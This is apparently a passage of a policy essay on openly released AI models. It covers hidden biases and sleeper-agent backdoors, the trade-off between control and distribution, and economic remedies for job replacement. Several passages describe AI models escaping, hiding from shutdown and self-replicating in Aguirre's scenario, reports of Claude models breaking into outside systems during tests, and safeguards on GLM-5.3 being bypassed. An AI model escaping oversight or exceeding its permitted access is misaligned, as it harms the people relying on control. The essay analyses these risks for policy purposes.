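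A downloaded model can't send data to its maker if the user keeps it offline, but the maker's influence can remain in the weights. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model normally wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time, but about 27% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an accidental result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. Even if it was accidental, a Tibetan activist who used R1 to build a website could have got less secure code than other users, with no sign that anything was wrong.

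Openness made this bias easier to discover, since CrowdStrike could run the original model thousands of times without DeepSeek's permission. Users can also correct a bias they know about. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that China censors. A deliberately hidden loyalty would be much harder to detect and remove, because nobody can yet reliably tell from a model's weights what it would do in every situation. In experiments with "sleeper agents", ordinary safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour.

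Countries that adopt Chinese open models could also become dependent on China. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that this would replace one dependency with another. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees giving the weights away as a commercial strategy for selling the cloud services and other products around them. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) adds that having access to a model isn't enough to know how to steer it or replace its suppliers.

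These are fair warnings, but depending on open models is less dangerous than depending on closed ones. If Z.ai stopped publishing models, its users would keep the ones they had and slowly fall behind, whereas Fable 5's users lost theirs in an evening. A country could use the slower decline to find another model or train its own people, provided it had started before the new models stopped coming.

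### Control or distribution

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak describes a trade-off between control and distribution. The danger from terrorists and criminals is a reason to control AI, for example by limiting the best models to governments and trusted companies or by restricting open release. The danger that a few people will take power is a reason to distribute it, for example through wide access and more openness about how governments and laboratories use AI. A measure that reduces one danger can therefore make the other worse.

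Barak rejects both extremes and prefers narrow restrictions aimed at measurable dangers. The right balance depends on the danger. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, so the priority there should be getting good tools to defenders. Barak is less sure who has the advantage with biological weapons, and sees restrictions on models as a way to gain time for better defences, such as early detection of new viruses.

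Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 shows that one decision can have good and bad effects on both sides of the trade-off. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Suppose a model like this finds 1,000 serious flaws, and software companies can fix 50 a week. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can start on nearly all 1,000. If the companies get it ten weeks before everyone else, they can fix 500 first, leaving 500 for attackers to exploit.

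During those ten weeks, however, anyone with access could know about hundreds of ways into other people's systems. A partner or government agency that kept some of them secret could use them for spying, or worse. A longer head start lets companies fix more flaws, but it also prolongs the unequal access. Open models would probably catch up within months, but by then the same small group might have a newer model, and it could stay ahead permanently in this way.

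Who gets access first also matters. When Mythos 5 returned, the American government first approved access for a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for other American and foreign partners. A foreign electricity company could be just as vulnerable to attack, but it would have to wait for approval from a government its customers can't vote for. Anthropic has also promised American officials earlier access to models that matter for national security. This should help them find dangerous flaws before release, but it also gives the most powerful government in the world a lead over everyone it might use the models against.

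Barak doubts that restricting the best models to laboratories and security agencies would be safe, because those uses are the most sensitive and mistakes there are easier to miss. Barak argues that if a model is reliable enough for those uses, companies should be able to make it safe enough for the public with strong safeguards and monitoring. A North Korean officer might try a model that could only refuse to help, but would hesitate to use a monitored one if doing so could expose the whole operation.

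But a dissident would have the same fear. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards, and Gladstein doesn't want this kind of record to exist. Barak suggests letting AI monitors read the data under rules that bar human access and strictly limit how long companies keep it. That could work well in a country with independent courts, but someone planning a protest against a dictator would have to trust the company to keep its promise under pressure. Running an open model on a private machine avoids the need for that trust.

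### Powers a personal model could restore

A personal model could most help people who lack information or professional help. It could explain a new law, compare a minister's promises with the budget, or draft an appeal against a benefits decision. Tech Policy Press lists legal analysis, recruiting volunteers and documenting human rights abuses among the ways activists can use AI. This help used to require money or expert friends, so a cheap model could give poor people some of the influence that rich people already have. They would still need a court to hear the appeal and a newspaper or website to publish the evidence.

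Organising is a less certain gain. A model can translate leaflets, plan a march and send reminders, but the march has an effect only if people come. Easier organising can also make public support harder to recognise. David Altman warns in the Journal of Democracy that political players and advocacy groups already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. A politician who gets 10,000 handwritten letters knows that thousands of people cared enough to write. If one person with a model can produce as many different letters in an afternoon, the politician has good reason to ignore them.

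A personal model can't restore the leverage people had from being able to withhold their work. Strikers could use their copy to help them negotiate, but the employer can download the same model and use it to do their jobs. Open release may even weaken strikes by making it cheaper to replace workers.

An open model also can't replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. The loyal AI officials that Barak worries about would never leak, blow the whistle or resign. A citizen's model could search a million pages of public records, but it couldn't find the secret memo that a human official would have given to a journalist. Barak doesn't want AI systems to decide when to leak secrets, and would rather give strong AI to the courts, legislatures and journalists who check the government. They would still need a legal right to see government records, and people willing to enforce that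 right when the government refused.

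## What can no longer be controlled after release, and which remedies still work

Nobody can watch, change or take away a private copy of an openly released model. This makes the copy reliable for a dissident, but also for an extortionist or a company that uses it to replace its staff. Open release therefore limits what a government can do later if voters decide that replacement has gone too far.

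### What a developer gives up

When developers publish a model's weights, they permanently lose the ability to monitor its use, repair its safeguards, ban users or withdraw it, as the British government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anyone with the weights can also train away the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Aguirre puts the cost of doing this to Meta's Llama 2 at about $200 in server fees.

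Safeguards of this kind matter little for replacement, because a model that does a bookkeeper's job is working as intended. The inability to cut off the supply of an openly released model matters more. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer in an evening. A government that wanted to stop schools from replacing their teachers could send a closed supplier a similar order, but nobody could carry out that order for Kimi K3.

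Open release also makes it harder to see how employers are using AI. The American payroll study could distinguish occupations where AI automates work from those where it augments work only because Anthropic had analysed its customers' conversations with Claude. There will be less of this evidence as employers move work to models on their own machines.

A published model still needs hardware to run on. A company that replaces 1,000 people with Kimi K3 needs dozens of expensive chips, or a contract with someone who has them. It also has an address and a bank account, and it files tax returns. An ordinary employer can't hide most of this the way hackers can, so mass replacement should be easier to regulate than cybercrime, even after the weights are public.

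### Aguirre's path from release to replacement

Aguirre's argument starts with a developer releasing AGI, someone stealing it, or the AGI copying its own weights to the outside world. No model is yet AGI in this sense, since even Fable 5.2 did acceptable work on only 41% of freelance projects. But Z.ai and Moonshot have deliberately published capable models, and Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers.

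Next, someone removes the safeguards, which already happens routinely. People then give the unrestricted copies all sorts of goals, and the copies pursue them without supervision. AI can already pursue goals without supervision to some extent. CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders and the test didn't penalize setting off alarms. OpenAI's closed models had broken into a real company.

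The argument then depends on released AGI being able to sustain itself. Aguirre expects it to open cryptocurrency wallets, earn money, rent servers, start more copies of itself and hide from anyone trying to stop it. He compares it to an invasive species such as the cane toad. Agents can do some of these things separately, but there is no well-documented case of a model supporting itself for months while people tried to shut it down.

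Open release would make it hard for such a model to survive by honest work. One copy of GLM-5.3 needs about ten H100 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, the copy has to earn $480 a day to keep running. Any hosting company could sell its customers the same work for close to the cost of the compute, so the copy would have almost nothing left to pay for a second one. It would have to steal money or computing power, or persuade people to support it.

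It would also have to spread faster than people removed it. Suppose 1,000 copies are running, new copies add 10% a week, and defenders shut down 15% a week. About 70 would be left after a year. If the rates were swapped, there would be more than 12,000.

Finally, Aguirre expects AGI to redesign itself without human help, within years or less, and to become a "successor species". AI already does much of the work this would take. Willison (2026) writes in *Open letters about AI development* that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with Claude Code. But an escaped copy running on ten rented chips would lack Anthropic's enormous data centres and thousands of staff.

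Aguirre calls this outcome "virtually inevitable" if AGI is widely released, which seems too strong because the later steps depend on abilities that AI may not acquire. But his essay also describes another path, in which companies and governments adopt AGI because it is useful, until no human institution has the power to change course. This would only require AI to do most work well and people to keep buying it, even if AI never escaped, hid or redesigned itself. Closed AGI could have the same result, and Aguirre accepts that even AGI under control would greatly speed up replacement.

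### Whether stronger models could contain weaker ones

The blogger Scott Alexander took a calmer view of open models in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). The best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. If the closed models were aligned and an open one turned out to be dangerous, people would have had six months of warning to prepare, and the defenders would still have the better AI.

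Alexander expects governments to respond to human misuse of open models by banning them. He thinks governments are far more willing to react to disasters than to prepare for them, so the ban would come after the first few billion dollars of damage from hacking, long before the internet collapses. He makes a similar argument about bioterrorism. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, he argues, and AI will make their attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack should kill few people but still cause a panic.

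The strongest objection, which Alexander raises himself, is that attacks are so rare that none might happen between those two points. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. Suppose someone attempts an attack every two years on average, at random times. If effectiveness doubles every six months, the chance of no attempt in that period is about 11%. If it doubles every two months, the chance is 47%. So the argument depends heavily on how fast AI improves.

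It also depends on the closed models being aligned, and Alexander says nobody currently knows how to align AI. A ban would stop new releases and make hosting companies drop the old models, but it couldn't retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

Drago and Laine make almost the same prediction about politics in *The Intelligence Curse*, but it worries them. They think a catastrophe would lead governments to centralise control of AI, which they consider the most likely way to trigger the intelligence curse. They would rather prevent the catastrophe with better defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring waste water for new diseases and using AI to rewrite insecure old software. These measures work whether an attacker's model is open or closed.

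Alexander's argument doesn't apply to replacement. A strong closed model can find a software flaw before a weaker open model exploits it, but it can't protect a translator's job, because it can translate too. There may also be no first disaster to react to, since unemployment could rise by a tenth of a percentage point a month for years without any particular month causing a panic. Alexander makes an exception for superintelligent AI, which would hide its plans until it was ready to strike, and mass replacement may need one too.

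Closed models aren't safe just because they are closed. The companies behind July's industry letter objected that these models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and incidents at Anthropic support this. During hacking tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems on four occasions. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some files, and the company discovered the fourth in August, seven months after it happened. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic could still find the fourth incident months later because it had the transcripts. If a stranger's copy of an open model had done the same thing, there might have been no transcript for anyone else to search.

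### Anthropic's position and its report on GLM-5.3

In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open models by American companies. Amodei responded that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. It could do this without publishing anything. His second fear was that powerful models would be misaligned, or that people would use them for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open models might be riskier in these ways, because developers can't easily monitor them and can't withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using them wouldn't help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

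Almost everyone who replaces workers on a large scale will be a legitimate business or a government, so rules for employers could address most of the replacement problem, even though they would do nothing about hackers.

Amodei wanted tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He doubted the industry letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared the opposite in biology, because someone might make a dangerous virus quickly while defending against it took years.

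Two months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had been the first model to show this ability, about five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though it could also help defenders.

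Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but government testers had already found much the same weakness in Kimi K3, another Chinese open model. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in tests by CAISI and UK AISI. The comparison with Claude probably understates the difference, because attackers who have the weights can remove the safeguards rather than work around them.

Nathan Lambert replied that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the hosting company Donweb, reports this and a test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Lambert's observation is a fair reason not to panic, but it is weak evidence of safety because a month is short and an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no record with a supplier.

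### What release tests measure

Public tests of open models around their release don't measure how far the models could replace people. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro only on cyber skills, and warned that the results don't apply to other abilities. The joint test of Kimi K3 was also limited to cyber skills. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 more broadly, covering its capabilities, security and safeguards, but a capability score doesn't show how many people an employer could do without. Even the compulsory tests that Amodei proposes would cover only cyber, biological and alignment risks, although he has also warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs.

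CAISI and UK AISI also published their results for Kimi K3 too late for workers to retrain before the planned release. The results came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, which was enough time to warn people who run computer networks.

An institute could test a new model's contribution to replacement by running it on the Remote Labor Index and calculating autoflation, the fall in the total bill for the projects, with and without it. If existing models cut the bill by 25% and adding the new one raised the reduction to 31%, the release would account for six percentage points. The institute could also repeat the calculation using wages from different countries, since cheap open models may matter most where wages are low.

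Such a test would be more useful as a warning than as a reason to block a release. No country has decided how much replacement is too much, and several small releases could each look harmless but together have a large effect.

### Who would have to obey each remedy

Whether a remedy still works after open release depends mainly on who has to obey it. Rules for model suppliers become much less effective once anyone can run the model, but rules for employers, owners and data centres still mostly work.

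| Remedy | Point of enforcement | Effect of open release |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI use | Model supplier or hosting company | Firms with their own chips can avoid it |
| Tax on compute | Data centre or chip seller | Still works, except for small models |
| Tax on profits | Owner | Still works, but model developers have less profit to tax |
| Public fund and cash payments | Owner, through the state | Still works if the fund owns more than model companies |
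| Roles reserved for people | Employer | Still works, but inspectors need access to the employer's records |
| Limits on pace | Developer and data centre | Works only for models that are not yet public |
| Staged or delayed release | Developer | Ends when the weights are public |
| Technology that augments people | Nobody, though employers can be paid to use it | Cheaper, but easier to turn into a replacement |

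### Taxes

Model suppliers could easily collect a tax on AI use, because they already count tokens to bill their customers. A firm that runs an open model on its own chips has no supplier billing it for tokens. A tax of $0.50 per task on hosted models would also give more firms a reason to buy chips, because the chips needed to run Kimi K3 would pay for themselves at about 410 tasks a day instead of 630. A government could require these firms to report their own use, as they report wages. But employees may notice if their employer underreports their pay, and nobody is in the same position to notice unreported tokens.

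A tax on compute is harder to avoid, because open and closed models need the same chips and a large data centre is difficult to hide. Its effect depends on whether chips are scarce. In the earlier example, scarcity raised the price of a task from $4 to $9, and chip owners received the extra $5. While the supply of chips stayed fixed, a tax of $3 per task would leave the price at $9 and reduce the owners' extra income to $2. If chips were plentiful, the tax would raise the price from $4 to $7, and a competing worker could charge $3 more. So the tax might mainly raise money at first, then slow replacement once chips are plentiful.

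Compute taxes have two serious gaps. Employers can rent chips in another country, so a government would have to tax imported computing as well. Small models that run on ordinary computers would also go untaxed. These have tended to match the best models from about a year earlier, so the tax would first stop working for the tasks that AI has been able to do the longest.

Taxes on profits are aimed at owners, whatever model they use, but open release changes which owners have profits. In the same example, a 50% tax would collect $4 per task from the closed supplier's markup. With an open model, it would collect nothing from the developer and, if chips were scarce, $2.50 per task from chip owners. Most of the remaining gain would go to customers, and a government could tax it only through sales taxes, which the unemployed also pay. A country with no chip makers, cloud companies or AI developers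 would have little profit of this kind to tax, whether models were open or closed.

### Public ownership and cash payments

Drago and Laine suggest a public fund with stakes in highly automated companies, which would have to pay a set percentage directly to citizens. If output grew fiftyfold while wages only doubled, 98% of income would go to owners of capital. A fund that owned a tenth of all capital would then receive 9.8% of output, or nearly five times today's national income.

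Open release makes the fund's choice of assets more important. Shares in model developers could become almost worthless if open competitors eliminated their profit margins, while shares in chip makers, data centres, energy and land would probably hold their value. A broad fund would not have to guess which assets will do well. It would also be easier to set up early, while the government still needs workers' taxes and workers can still strike.

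Cash payments don't depend on who controls the models, but AI could make it very easy to file false claims for them. The Intelligence Curse proposes digital tokens that prove someone is a real person without revealing their identity. It also suggests constitutional guarantees that governments will meet people's basic needs. These guarantees would help only while courts could enforce them, so cash payments protect people's income much better than their power.

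### Roles reserved for people

To protect people's power, governments could reserve certain jobs for them. Drago and Laine want to ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on boards, or serving as senior executives. Banks and company registries could enforce most of this by checking that the owner or director is a person. They wouldn't need to know anything about the model, so the ban would apply to GLM-5.3 as much as to Claude.

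A law could reserve a role for people, but the hard part would be stopping a human director from signing whatever the model recommends. If a benefits office used a closed model, an inspector could ask the supplier for records of how the office used it, but if the model were open, the only records might be on the office's own machines. The law would therefore also need to make employers keep those records and let inspectors test whether officials catch the model's mistakes.

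Reserving every job for humans would be extremely expensive, and customers could buy the same services from abroad. Reserving only the jobs of judges, election officials and military commanders would cost far less and do more to protect people's political power, but the government would have to enforce the rule against itself.

### Slowing down

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that it had 1,224 signatures by the next day, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. The signatories feared that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to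 develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The AI workers who signed the letter asked for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, not for a slowdown now, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They accept that no company can realistically slow down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the letter was too mild about the danger. But the milder wording probably drew more signatures from the people whose cooperation a slowdown would need.

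Limits on the pace of development could also cover open developers, because training a frontier model takes a large data centre whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights. The limits would have to include China. If only American closed laboratories stopped, Chinese open models could catch up within four to ten months, unless they depend so heavily on distillation that they would stall too. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed the letter, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

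Even a worldwide pause wouldn't stop existing models from replacing people. In the earlier invented example, AI had taken over only 1.2% of all work because employers had handed over just a tenth of the work it could do. They could still raise that share to 12% if AI never improved again. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill has the same limitation. A government could order closed suppliers to withdraw some of their models, but it couldn't withdraw the open ones.

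Delaying a release works only until the weights are out. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The reporters Baptista and Chen quote an observer who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. The delay set a good precedent, but Fasano and colleagues still got past the safeguards easily, and the partners' early access may have helped more than the safeguards did.

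A voluntary delay also depends on every developer with a similar model holding back. If five laboratories each have an independent 80% chance of doing so for a year, the chance that all five do is about 33%. Aguirre favours strong legal liability, which could make developers more cautious because they can't repair an open model after release. But even a year's delay would be short compared with the time workers need to train for another profession.

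### Technology that keeps people useful

Drago and Laine's preferred remedy is to keep people economically necessary for as long as possible. They want developers to build fewer agents that do a whole job and more tools that do part of it, such as finding information or comparing plans, while a person makes the decisions. They also want small businesses to be able to train models on their local knowledge and keep control of that data. Eventually, each person might have an AI that closely follows their judgement and earns them income, which the state would tax as theirs.

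They don't expect this to last forever, but in 2025 they hoped it would last at least a few years. On the trends they cited, it would be almost seven years before AI could reliably complete software tasks that take a person a month. AI has since improved faster than that, so the period may be shorter than they hoped.

Open weights are part of this plan. Drago and Laine worry about AI that costs $20,000 a year, which is cheap enough for a company to replace an employee but too expensive for most individuals to use themselves. Competition from open models would push the price down. But if the price fell to $2,000, a company replacing an employee who costs $60,000 a year would save $58,000 instead of $40,000. The employee could then afford the tool, but to avoid being replaced would still need knowledge, data or customers that the company couldn't get any other way.

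A developer can sell an assistant that always waits for a person's decision, but once the model's weights are public, anyone can connect it to software that lets it act alone. Nobody can prevent this after release, so governments would have to influence employers instead, for example by buying public hospitals and schools tools that assist staff rather than replace them.

Governments could also stop charging employers payroll tax. If a worker earns $50,000 and the employer pays another 15% in payroll tax, an AI system that does the same job saves money if it costs less than $57,500. Without the tax, it would have to cost less than $50,000. The government would need to replace the lost revenue, perhaps by taxing compute, but the payroll tax cut would give employers the same incentive to keep workers whether the AI was open or closed.
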